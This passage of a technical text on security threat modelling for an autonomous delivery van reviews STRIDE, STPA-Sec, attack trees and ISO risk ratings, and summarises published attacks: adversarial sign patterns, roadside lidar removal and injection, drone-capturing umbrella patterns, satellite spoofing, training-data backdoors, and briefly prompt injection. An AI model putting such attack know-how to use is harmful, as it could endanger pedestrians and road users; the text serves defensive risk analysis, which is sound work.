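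1. The planner does not brake although a person is in the van's path.
2. The planner brakes although the road is clear.
3. The planner brakes too late to stop in time.
4. The planner releases the brakes too soon.

For each of these, the analysts look for circumstances in which the planner would do it, including circumstances that an attacker could create.

The early release leads to a threat that STRIDE would probably not uncover. The developers had decided that the van should brake fully at the first detection and release the brakes if neither the next four frames nor the lidar confirms it. Suppose an attacker has deceived the lidar and disturbs the camera's view so that the detector finds the woman 9 m ahead in only one frame out of ten. The van brakes for 0.4 seconds, slowing from 8.33 to 6.33 m/s, then coasts for 0.6 seconds until the next detection. It has now travelled about 6.7 m.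 The second burst of braking slows it to 4.33 m/s, or about 16 km/h, and it hits her at that speed. If it had kept braking after the first detection, it would have stopped about 2 m short of her.

Analysts using STRIDE on the same function would list tampering with both sensors, but the checklist would not direct them to the release rule, which works as the developers intended. The STPA-Sec analysis results in a design constraint that the van must not release the brakes merely because confirmation is missing.

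STPA-Sec has gaps where STRIDE is strong. Stealing a recording would invade the privacy of passers-by but would not affect any braking command, so the analysis of this function will miss it. The analysis will include the contractor's annotators only if the analysts extend the control structure to cover the van's development as well as its operation. After the analysts write "the detector reports an empty road", they still have to work out whether the attacker changed the scene, the frames or the weights. With STRIDE, they examine those elements one at a time.

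An attack tree can combine the two results. Its root is the outcome the attacker wants, and each branch breaks an outcome down into the steps that would produce it, some of them alternatives and some needed together. The developers can put an unsafe command from STPA-Sec at the root and the threats from STRIDE at the ends of the branches:

- The planner does not brake for a person in the van's path, because both of these are true:
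  - The detector reports nobody, because the attacker has done one of the following:
    - changed the scene
    - changed the frames between the camera and the computer
    - replaced the weights
    - planted a backdoor in the training data and brought its trigger to the street
  - The lidar reports no obstacle, because the attacker has done one of the following:
    - deceived it from the street
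    - changed its data inside the van

Even this small tree, which leaves out attacks on the planner and the brakes, contains eight combinations. An attacker who breaks into the van's internal network may be able to change the camera frames and the lidar data together, so the second sensor would add little protection against that attacker, although the tree treats each combination as needing two successes. Jaal and Bahsi note that attack trees illustrate scenarios well but do not help to model the system, so a tree cannot replace the diagram.

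### Evidence that the methods work

Researchers have proposed these methods more often than they have tested them, partly because nobody has a complete list of threats to compare the results with. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which found that STRIDE is slow and that analysts using it overlook threats. One study also found that written descriptions of the system and its threats are sometimes more useful than the diagram for checking whether a list is complete. The van's developers should therefore keep notes with their diagram.

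In *Asset-driven Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) tested whether people without security training could produce a good list of threats with a tool called ThreatFinderAI. The user draws the system with symbols for AI assets, such as training data, and the tool looks up threats to those assets in a database of 96. Four experts first analysed a platform for clinical data by hand and found 44 threats. Seven participants with no knowledge of cybersecurity then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with the tool.

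The experts judged that four of the seven participants found all the relevant threats and that the other three missed several. One of the four was a pharmacist who knew little or nothing about AI, while a software graduate with some theoretical knowledge of it was among those who missed threats. The participants also produced many false positives. They rated the tool's usability at 62 out of 100 on average, with individual scores from 45 to 85.

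The result is encouraging, but the database already contained every threat the experts had found, so participants only had to mark the right assets for the tool to list the right threats. The study shows that some lay people can do this for one system that somebody has described to them. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the experts' list was complete. For the van, such a tool could give the security engineer a first list of threats, but the engineer would still have to remove the false positives and add threats that come from the street.

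The pedestrian detector that Zhang and colleagues analysed is much closer to the van. Their diagram has 16 elements, including a source of images and a supplier of pretrained models. A team rated how likely each of the six STRIDE threats was for each element, and only six of the 96 ratings were high. Five of these concerned the source of the images or the flow that brings them into the system, and the sixth was denial of service against one of the processes. This supports working on the inputs first, although the ratings are one team's judgement.

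Zhang and colleagues then chose defences and tested them on CityPersons, a set of street images from German cities. When they poisoned training labels with a probability of 10 per cent, the defences reduced the miss rate on reasonably visible pedestrians from 21.7 to 12.8 per cent. When they instead slightly changed the pixels of the test images, the defences reduced the miss rate from 35.6 to 14.9 per cent. Without an attack, the defences raised the miss rate from 9.9 to 11.4 per cent.

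These are good results for the defences, but they provide little evidence about the threat analysis. Both attacks were well known, and a team could have chosen the same defences without drawing a diagram. Testing the analysis would require comparing its list with attacks the team did not know about, or with the list of a team that used another method. The pixel changes also require an attacker who can edit the image after the camera has taken it, whereas the van's most likely attacker can change only the scene.

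Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared three methods, including ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, by applying them to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports with the help of large language models. They checked the results against a list of ten common risks for such models, nine of which applied to the system. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine, and the third method covered three. None of them covered the supply chain or what happens when other software accepts a model's output without checking it.

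Seven of the company's developers read a report on the results and gave ThreatFinderAI the highest ratings. One wrote about a data leak, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". But the developers had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions.

Only some of these findings apply to the van. The two methods with the widest coverage owed part of it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads. The van's detector does not follow written instructions. The gaps in the methods' coverage are more relevant, because the van depends on a supplier's network, a contractor's labels and open-source training code, and its planner acts on the detector's output. If the developers use any of these three methods, they should add the supply chain and the path from the detector to the brakes to their analysis.

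### When to stop

A list of threats is never complete, so the developers need to know when to stop adding to it and start rating the threats they have. They can stop when they have checked every element on the diagram against every STRIDE category that applies to it, and recorded either a threat or a reason why there is none. They should also have traced every unsafe command to at least one attack or explained why no attack could cause it. Within an attack tree, they can stop dividing a step once it is specific enough for someone to judge how hard it would be. For example, "compromise the data" is too vague to judge and needs to be divided into steps such as "delete boxes through a contractor's account".

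If there is time, two teams can list threats separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many both have missed, much as biologists estimate fish populations. Suppose that one team finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The first team has found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80 per cent, so its 20 threats are probably about 80 per cent of a total of 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are missing. The true number is likely to be higher, because the calculation assumes that the teams miss threats independently, and a threat that is hard for one team to spot is often hard for the other. A large estimate, such as twenty missing threats, would be a good reason to continue, though a small one does not prove that the list is complete.

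A poor list is usually easy to recognise because some of its entries have no route to harm. Model inversion, for example, is an attack that reconstructs training data from a model. It belongs on the van's list only if someone can say whose data the attacker would recover and which security goal that would defeat. One of Jaal and Bahsi's reviewers made a similar point by asking for an impact beside each threat.

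A list with no threats to the training data suggests that the team started its diagram at the camera. If every entry concerns the neural network, the team has probably copied a catalogue and forgotten the update channel, the cable and the planner. An entry such as "adversarial attack on the detector" is too general, and the developers can fix it by writing out the whole scenario: a passer-by without access to the van puts a printed pattern beside a crossing, the detector fails to report a woman standing next to it, the lidar does not make the planner brake, and the van hits her.

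## What attacks on perception and control have achieved

In the threat scenario with the printed pattern beside the crossing, the detector, the lidar and the planner all have to fail during the same approach. Researchers have made each of them fail, but mostly on different machines. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) separates attacks on a model in isolation from attacks that make the whole system fail. Most papers report the success rate against a model, usually the share of images in which its output was wrong. The van's developers need the success rate against a vehicle, which is the share of runs in which it did something it should not have done.

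### Altered traffic signs

Stop signs are the usual target in this research. The 2018 RP2 attack used stickers to hide them from an object detector. With full knowledge of the detector, it succeeded in 63.5 per cent of cases, but the rate fell to 18.9 per cent on models the stickers were not designed for. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using speed-limit signs altered in ways that people would find hard to notice.

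In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how far such results extend to cars on sale. They rebuilt RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE, and designed each on two public models because they knew nothing about the software in the cars. They then drove four recent car models at 5 mph towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park, in afternoon sun. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, running each three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent against unfamiliar models.

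The results behind this average are uneven. RP2, which had a success rate of 18.9 per cent in its original paper, was one of the two attacks that worked every time. FTE had the best original rate, 89.8 per cent, and fooled none of the cars. Three runs are also few, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the car displayed the sign to its driver, so a successful attack means that a symbol was missing from the dashboard, not that the car drove through a junction.

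Memory was part of the explanation. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted to it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently of the others. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is xᵐ. Making the car detect a sign that is not there takes only one success, so the chance of doing so is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding works in 3 per cent of approaches and faking in 97 per cent.

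Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to success rates they had measured outdoors at distances of up to 30 m. RP2, with full knowledge of the model, had an average success rate of 56.8 per cent, but only 6.6 per cent over a whole approach. SIB's rate fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent. Against unfamiliar models, SIB hid a real sign in an estimated 12.4 per cent of approaches, while the same paper's method for faking signs worked in 64.2 per cent.

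The van brakes at the first detection of a pedestrian, so it resembles the cars with a memory. It needs 6.9 m to stop and sees 30 m ahead, which leaves about 28 frames in which a single detection would save the woman. An attacker who can hide her in 90 per cent of frames would hide her in all 28 about 5 per cent of the time, and one who can hide her in 98 per cent would do so 57 per cent of the time. Both figures assume independent frames, so they understate the attacker's chances, because misses come in runs. Distance also matters, since RP2 worked almost every time beyond 20 m but only 10 per cent of the time between 5 and 10 m. Making the van brake for no reason is far easier, because one false detection is enough.

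### Lidar spoofing

Spoofing means sending a sensor false signals. A removal attack on a lidar uses laser light to make real objects vanish from the measurements, and an injection attack uses it to make nonexistent objects appear. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that earlier experiments had reached target speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 m. They built a roadside device that tracks a moving vehicle and starts its attack from 110 m away.

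They tested the removal attack on a closed private road, where a licensed driver drove the car carrying the lidar and a pedestrian stood 2 m outside the lane. The car approached four times at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, and the researchers recorded how often a learned detector missed the pedestrian in the lidar data. The attacker did not need to know when the Livox Horizon would fire, but used knowledge of the scan timing against the Hesai AT128, which marks its own pulses so that it can recognise their reflections. The table gives the results at 30 km/h, the van's speed. The misses without an attack are calculated from the published detection rates.

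| Distance to pedestrian | Livox: missed under attack | Livox: missed without attack | AT128: missed under attack | AT128: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 67% | 50% | 44% | 68% |
| 10–20 m | 78% | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 0% | 45% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 86% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 97% | 30% |

The Livox figures are strong evidence that someone at the roadside can hide a pedestrian from a moving lidar. At 60 km/h the attack still succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time down to 20 m, which is the braking distance at that speed. The van is slower, so it can stop in a shorter distance. It would get about 12 lidar scans between 20 and 10 m, if its lidar scans ten times a second. At that range the detector found the pedestrian in 22 per cent of scans despite the attack. If detections were independent between scans, the van would have a 95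 per cent chance of detecting the pedestrian at least once while it could still stop. They probably are not independent, so the real chance is lower.

The AT128 figures show much less than the headline rates suggest, because within 30 m the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, and the attack made little consistent difference. The sensor itself was still vulnerable. In stationary tests the attack removed all its measurement points within the targeted area, and it hid a car 12 m from another lidar of the same type in 98 per cent of cases. Defenders should take the driving result as a sign of a poor detector rather than as evidence that marked pulses protect pedestrians.

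Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 m before an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it hit the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h, a speed the researchers chose to avoid damaging the site. In an injection test at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Injection required an older type of lidar with a predictable scan pattern, and newer sensors that vary their timing prevent this form of injection.

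The software that failed to find the inflatable car used a fixed rule, rather than a learned model, to group nearby lidar points into objects, and the attack had removed the points. The van's emergency brake has no learned components either, but if it takes its distances from the same lidar, it will miss the same pedestrian.

Attackers can also mislead a vehicle about its location through its lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a roadside attack meant to push a vehicle out of its lane, and claims the first real-world demonstration of such an attack on a lidar-equipped robot travelling a long distance. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the route and the type of lidar, and that the victim locates itself by lidar alone. The first two assumptions would fit a delivery van that visits the same streets every day, but whether the van relies on lidar alone depends on its design.

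### Drones and satellite navigation

Some drones follow a person by keeping a box around them in the camera image. When the box shrinks, which normally means the person is moving away, the drone flies closer. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking network draw the box too small. The drone approaches, the pattern shrinks the box again, and this repeats until the drone crashes or is close enough to catch in a net. On a drone the researchers had built, whose model they knew completely, the attack always brought the drone close enough. They then used it on three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, without knowing their software, and demonstrated captures and crashes.

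In this attack, the system amplified the model's error, because each wrong movement brought the drone nearer to the pattern on the umbrella. The researchers measured the drone's movement as well as the network's output. A tracking drone that estimates distance only from the size of a bounding box has no second measurement to check it against, whereas the van could compare its camera with its lidar.

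The evidence on landing is weaker. *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) simulated a drone that lands on a moving vehicle using markers on it. The attacker changes the markers in the camera images and falsifies other sensor readings to match, so that the mission fails without setting off the drone's anomaly detector. The attacker must be able to write to several data flows inside the drone, so this is closer to an intrusion than to a physical attack such as a printed poster. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) cites physical attacks that worked against downward-looking aerial detectors in varying light and at varying altitudes.

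Satellite-navigation spoofing is the conventional threat to compare with these attacks. An attacker transmits imitation satellite signals, and the receiver calculates a false position. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports successful attacks on commercial civilian receivers, and another that diverted a vehicle's navigation from the intended route. The attacker does not have to fool a neural network, so needs no knowledge of one, and replacing the model does not help the defender.

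Noise and incomplete knowledge of the receiver also often limit the attack's precision to the order of metres, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. Vehicles also compare the satellite position with motion sensors, lidar and cameras. But one team cited in the survey waited until the satellite signal outweighed the other sensors, then shifted the estimated position far enough to take a vehicle off the road. For a drone that relies mainly on satellite navigation, a threat modeller should rank this attack above the umbrella attack. The order is less obvious for the van, because a false position might take it onto the pavement but would not hide a pedestrian from its detector.

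### Poisoned models and learned controllers

There is much less evidence about attacks that begin before deployment. *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) examines backdoors, also called Trojans, in drones that land themselves. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite a backdoor planted in a lidar detector through its training data. In *SoK* (2022), a survey of AI security in automated driving, only 6 of 54 attack papers attacked through software or networks, a category that includes backdoors, malware and remote break-ins. The others concentrated on what an attacker can do from outside the vehicle.

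In the CityPersons test, poisoned labels roughly doubled the undefended detector's miss rate, but the test was entirely digital. A detector with a miss rate that high might also fail its acceptance test, whereas a backdoor would not change the ordinary test score. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a careful saboteur would do.

The surveys cover little work on attacks against learned controllers. Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving, in which one model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, and 50 of the 54 attack papers in the 2022 survey concern systems built from separate modules. Success rates from those systems should not be applied to a learned controller, because some of the attacks fail only when a later module corrects the error, and an end-to-end controller has fewer places where that correction can happen.

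The nearest well-studied component is trajectory prediction, which estimates where other road users will go next. Researchers have caused dangerous predictions by driving a second vehicle along a carefully chosen path, but sustaining the error over six frames was substantially harder than causing it in one. In one physical demonstration, objects placed around a parked car made the victim vehicle predict that the car would move, and brake hard. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, would not run a prediction for a stationary object.

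### Why model-level success may not reach the vehicle

The parked car illustrates a more general problem. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and call the result a driving system, but a real system also contains many small rules that decide when to use each component. Earlier studies attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack on that predictor could succeed in every test and still have no effect on an ordinary street with clear markings.

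Tracking stops many attacks on detectors. A tracker links detections from frame to frame and tolerates a few missing ones, so it still reports a pedestrian whom the detector briefly misses to the planner. The 2022 *SoK* cites an estimate that an attack on camera detection alone can succeed in up to 98 per cent of cases without affecting the tracker.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, is another obstacle for attackers. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the camera may still detect the pedestrian. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation that Zhang, Luo and colleagues list, researchers had tested only 4 on a system with fusion. Some attacks do succeed against fusion. One team designed an object that neither the camera nor the lidar detected correctly. Another changed only the lidar data, but in an area chosen so that the lidar outweighed the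 camera in the combined result. The van's developers should take the two-sensor object seriously, because a single person could leave it in the road.

A false object has to appear close to a vehicle to make it brake hard, and a real object has to stay hidden until the vehicle is too close to stop. Both are difficult to achieve because nearby objects fill more of the image and return more laser points. Spoofing an object within 5 m of a modern lidar remains difficult. Rain, low sun or a dirty lens can also stop a pattern optimised on a computer from working, and attackers rarely know the victim's exact sensors and software.

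None of this reliably helps the defender, because later modules can also enlarge a small error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested this by simulating errors on recorded driving data. When they switched the label of a nearby vehicle between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker discarded the car's history and the predictor stopped forecasting its path, even though the detector reported an object there throughout. In another trial they delayed the lidar data by one second, and the fused detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. An attacker of the van might therefore do well to make the detector confuse classes, which takes less precision than hiding a person from it.

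Only a test of the whole vehicle can show which effect prevails, and researchers seldom run one. The 2022 *SoK* counted 63 works on attacks and defences in automated driving, of which 16 tested the complete system. For camera-based object detection, which is the van's case, the share was 7.4 per cent. Among the drone attacks in a comparable survey, it was 100 per cent. Cost is probably one reason, as the survey mentions a price of about $250,000 for a research vehicle, and crashing a drone costs less. Several of the experiments described here have narrowed this gap in testing since 2022, but the 2025 figure of 4 in 59 for sensor fusion suggests that it has not closed.

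### The dispute over realism

Researchers disagree about what a threat modeller should conclude. Some argue that published attacks assume an attacker with more knowledge or access than is realistic. Grosse and colleagues made this argument about poisoning after asking practitioners who could reach their data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues make it about sensors, citing a satellite-spoofing attack whose designer needs the victim's own lidar image, which a stranger is unlikely to have. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker no inside knowledge, and most of the attacks failed, which also supports this view.

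The opposing view is that these limits are temporary. Once a team had solved the problem of aiming, the range of lidar spoofing in moving tests rose from 15 m or less to 110 m, and the speed from 5 to 60 km/h. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it, and their umbrella worked on commercial drones even without that step. Printed patterns are also cheap to reproduce, and theirs was designed to work with people and backgrounds it had not been optimised for, so someone who bought such an umbrella would not need to understand it.

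Missing code slows the copying of attacks but does not prevent it. In the 2022 *SoK*, at most 7 of 34 papers from security conferences had published their code, and only 1 of 12 papers on sensor attacks had done so. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three sign attacks without the original code, using the papers and advice from the original researchers. Their versions reached 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent, compared with the 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent reported in the papers. However, Wang and colleagues are experts, and a vandal would not get the same help from the researchers.

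Part of the disagreement is about which success rate matters. The rate of 6.67 per cent over four cars applies to an attacker who picks a car and a pattern at random. An attacker who can try several patterns will settle on the one that works, which on the vulnerable car succeeded three times out of three. All vans in a fleet run the same weights, so a pattern that fools one will probably fool the rest. Testing is also easier for an attacker, who can try a poster on every passing van, than for a researcher, who has to rent a road and keep people off it.

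The sceptics are nevertheless right about the scenario at the crossing. There is little evidence that a passer-by with no inside knowledge could hide a pedestrian from a camera and a lidar at once for long enough to cause a collision. There is much better evidence for making a vehicle stop, and for hiding objects from a lidar with purpose-built equipment. Published ratings do not always follow this pattern. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates the feasibility of using a deceptive object or sticker as medium, because the attacker has to be physically near, and that of poisoning the training data as high, because injecting images is easy. This is true for the van's annotation contractor, or where a data set accepts public uploads, but in most of the cases that Grosse and colleagues surveyed, outsiders could not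 reach the training data at all.

### Demonstrations and recorded incidents

Researchers carried out all the experiments described above, using their own or borrowed vehicles, closed sites, recorded data or simulators. The experiments show what is possible, but not how often anyone tries it. Yousseef and colleagues describe the Jeep Cherokee and Tesla Model S exploits as real-world incidents, which can obscure this difference because security researchers carried out both. Those exploits were also conventional attacks on the vehicles' connected electronics and did not deceive a learned component.

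Two reports about autonomous vehicles in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey are the closest thing to an incident record for learned components in vehicles. The practitioners who made them doubted that they had seen an attack, but they may have had no means of telling. A pattern printed on a sheet of paper beside a crossing leaves no trace in a vehicle's software, and the attacker can remove it afterwards. If the van hit someone next to it, the log would contain an empty list of detections, as it would after an ordinary miss. Only the saved images would show the pattern, and an investigator would have to know to look for it.

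## Rating the risks

The van's developers now have a list of threat scenarios and a rough idea of what comparable attacks have achieved. They lack the resources to defend against every scenario equally, so they rate the risk of each one. ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard for road vehicles, sets out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for attacks. A missed pedestrian can belong both there and in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that ISO 26262 sets out for malfunctions.

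### TARA step by step

Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, work through the standard's example of a car headlamp. Analysts first list the assets and the property of each that needs protection, which may be confidentiality, integrity or availability. The message that switches the lamp on or off, for instance, needs integrity. The damage scenario then describes the harm to road users, in this case that the lamp goes out at night and the car hits a tree. The threat scenario gives the cause, a faked message. The attack path lists the actions that would lead to it. Here the attacker breaks into the navigation computer over Bluetooth and makes it send false signals, which another computer forwards to the lamp.

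Analysts rate the impact of the damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, financial, operational and privacy harm. They rate the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the most feasible one. The risk value, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), comes from a matrix. This is the standard's example, which companies may replace with their own:

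| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The crash has a severe impact and the Bluetooth path has medium feasibility, so the risk is 4. A second threat scenario, in which the attacker floods the network and the headlamp stays on low beam, has a moderate impact and low feasibility, so its risk is 2.

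In the last step, the company decides how to treat each risk. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with a countermeasure, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. If the company retains a risk because of an assumption, it should write the assumption down so that someone notices when it stops being true.

### Points for effort

The standard gives three example methods for rating feasibility. The most detailed one measures attack potential, which is the effort an attack takes. Analysts score five factors and add up the scores.

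| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, including finding the weakness and developing the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity, or access to the target | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
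| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A sum of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) give the same points and thresholds. An older scale from EVITA, a research project on vehicle security, differs in one place. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, it gives 10 points for up to six months, where the standard's example gives 17.

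The other two methods are less suitable for the van. One is based only on the attacker's route to the target, and rates a network attack as high, an adjacent one as medium, a local one as low and a physical one as very low. The other uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scheme for scoring software flaws. Breier and Hou show that both methods rate every attack that needs physical access to a component as very low, however weak the component is. A poster in the street fits neither method well. For a severe impact, the risk is 2 if the analyst classes the poster as a physical attack and 4 if they class it as adjacent.

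### The same pattern rated twice

In the scenario with the printed pattern beside the crossing, the van's detector misses a woman and the van hits her, so the impact is severe. The developers first rate the attack as though the van had only its camera. They rate it once for an expert who develops the pattern and once for someone who copies a published pattern that works on the van.

| Factor | Expert who develops it | Person who copies it |
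|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months of design and outdoor trials: 17 | Up to a week to print it and put it up: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Restricted, the network the developers started from: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, a public street: 1 | Easy, a public street: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised, the computer from a scrapped van: 4 | Standard, a printer: 0 |
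| Sum | 31 | 2 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |
| Risk value | 2 | 5 |

The van and the pattern are the same in both columns. The risk rises from 2 to 5 because somebody has published the pattern.

The expert's rating also changes easily with the time estimate and the points assigned to it. If the work takes one month instead of six, the sum falls to 18, feasibility becomes medium and the risk is 4. If six months scores 10 points, as in EVITA, the sum is 24, feasibility is low and the risk is 3. The same pattern can therefore receive any feasibility rating on the scale, even when the arithmetic is correct.

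Breier and Hou found the same problem with attacks on vehicle electronics. They rated an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a computer while it checks its software. It scored 27 points for the attacker who discovered it and between 11 and 21 for a follower who repeated it, depending on how easily the follower could reach the computer. They note that smart-card evaluators rate the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, and that ISO/SAE 21434 does not. They solve this by rating the follower's effort, because vehicles can stay in service for more than a decade and a published method remains available to everyone for the rest of that time.

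The van's developers should do the same, but they should count an attack as published only if it was published against a detector similar to their own. Known sign attacks mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on production cars. If the developers gave every pattern in the literature a 5, the rating would no longer help them choose. Printing the published patterns and trying them on their detector costs little, and they can use the follower's points for any that work.

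### Adding the lidar

The van also has a lidar, so the attacker has to deceive two sensors. Copying a published roadside device that hides objects from a lidar might require a month (4), an expert (6), public knowledge (0), easy access (1) and bespoke equipment (7). The sum is 18, or medium feasibility, compared with 2 for the copied pattern.

The sources disagree about how to combine two steps when an attacker needs both. *Risk Assessment Graphs* adds the two steps' sums, which gives 20, low feasibility and a risk of 3. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the higher score for each factor and adds those, which gives 18, medium feasibility and a risk of 4. EVITA uses the lower of the two feasibility ratings, which also gives medium. Adding the sums counts the expert twice if one person carries out both steps. Taking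 the higher score for each factor ignores the difficulty of making both attacks work during the same few seconds. Neither of these rules is clearly right, so the developers should record the higher risk.

Either way, the lidar lowers the risk from 5 only if it would make the van brake when the camera reports nobody. Breier and Hou propose that analysts give a countermeasure no credit until they have evidence that it works. They wrote the rule for electronic hardware, but it suits the lidar too. The risk therefore stays at 5 until someone has tested the lidar in this situation.

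### HARA and its three scales

In a HARA, analysts combine a malfunction, such as failing to brake, with a driving situation, such as approaching a crossing. They rate this hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means the driver or others at risk can hardly avoid the harm.

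The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for finding the level by adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Events with lower sums need only ordinary quality management. The shortcut matches the standard's table, which starts at class 1 on each scale.

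For the van, a collision with a pedestrian is S3, and a town street is E4. Controllability is less certain. According to the same paper, the controllability rating generally rises to C3 in highly automated vehicles because the driver may be unable to intervene, which makes the event ASIL D. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, includes simple rating rules that assign C2 when there is no driver, which would make the event ASIL C. The lower rating might be defensible if pedestrians can often jump aside, but the van's developers should not count on that, because a pedestrian may be old or looking at a phone.

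These rules are crude. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.17 for the ASIL and the best language model scored 0.26, which suggests that another team's ratings are hard to reproduce.

TARA takes its safety ratings from ISO 26262, as HARA does, so an S3 injury counts as a severe impact. However, analysts carry out a HARA as if the item had no internal safety mechanisms, as *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) explains. The van's emergency brake therefore does not lower the ASIL of the function it protects. In a TARA, a countermeasure can lower the feasibility of an attack and therefore the risk.

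### A joint analysis of perception networks

Pavlitska and colleagues combine hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) with threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) for neural networks that interpret camera images. Analysts define the system once for both analyses, then study what it does and what needs protecting. They list hazards and threats side by side, and rate the hazards with HARA and the threats with TARA. The results are safety goals from the HARA and risk treatment decisions from the TARA.

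They apply this to five limitations of neural networks. A network may generalise poorly to scenes unlike its training data, need too much computing power, be impossible to explain, produce implausible results such as a floating pedestrian, or lack robustness to small changes in its input. The table gives one of their threat scenarios for each.

| Limitation | Threat scenario | Feasibility | Risk |
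|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | An unfamiliar object makes the network fail | Medium | High |
| Efficiency | Rapid changes in the scene slow the network down | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability | A manipulated input causes an error that nobody can trace | Medium | Medium |
| Plausibility | An object that makes no sense in the scene causes a wrong control decision | Low | Medium |
| Robustness | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium | High |

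Comparing the safety and security analyses is useful because a limitation can matter more in one than in the other. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that implausible outputs are a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem, since an attacker can provoke them deliberately. In the HARA, they rate the corresponding hazard C2 because a driver might regain control. The van has no driver, so its developers could not copy that rating.

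The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements, made without incident data or a panel of experts. They gave a short reason for each feasibility rating instead of adding up points for the five factors. Their overview of standards wrongly dates ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, to 2022. It appeared in December 2024, and their reference list has the right year.

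They rate the unfamiliar object as only medium in feasibility because such inputs are rare. But an input that rarely occurs by accident can still be easy to produce on purpose. A van may seldom meet a strange object by chance, but someone can carry one into the road.

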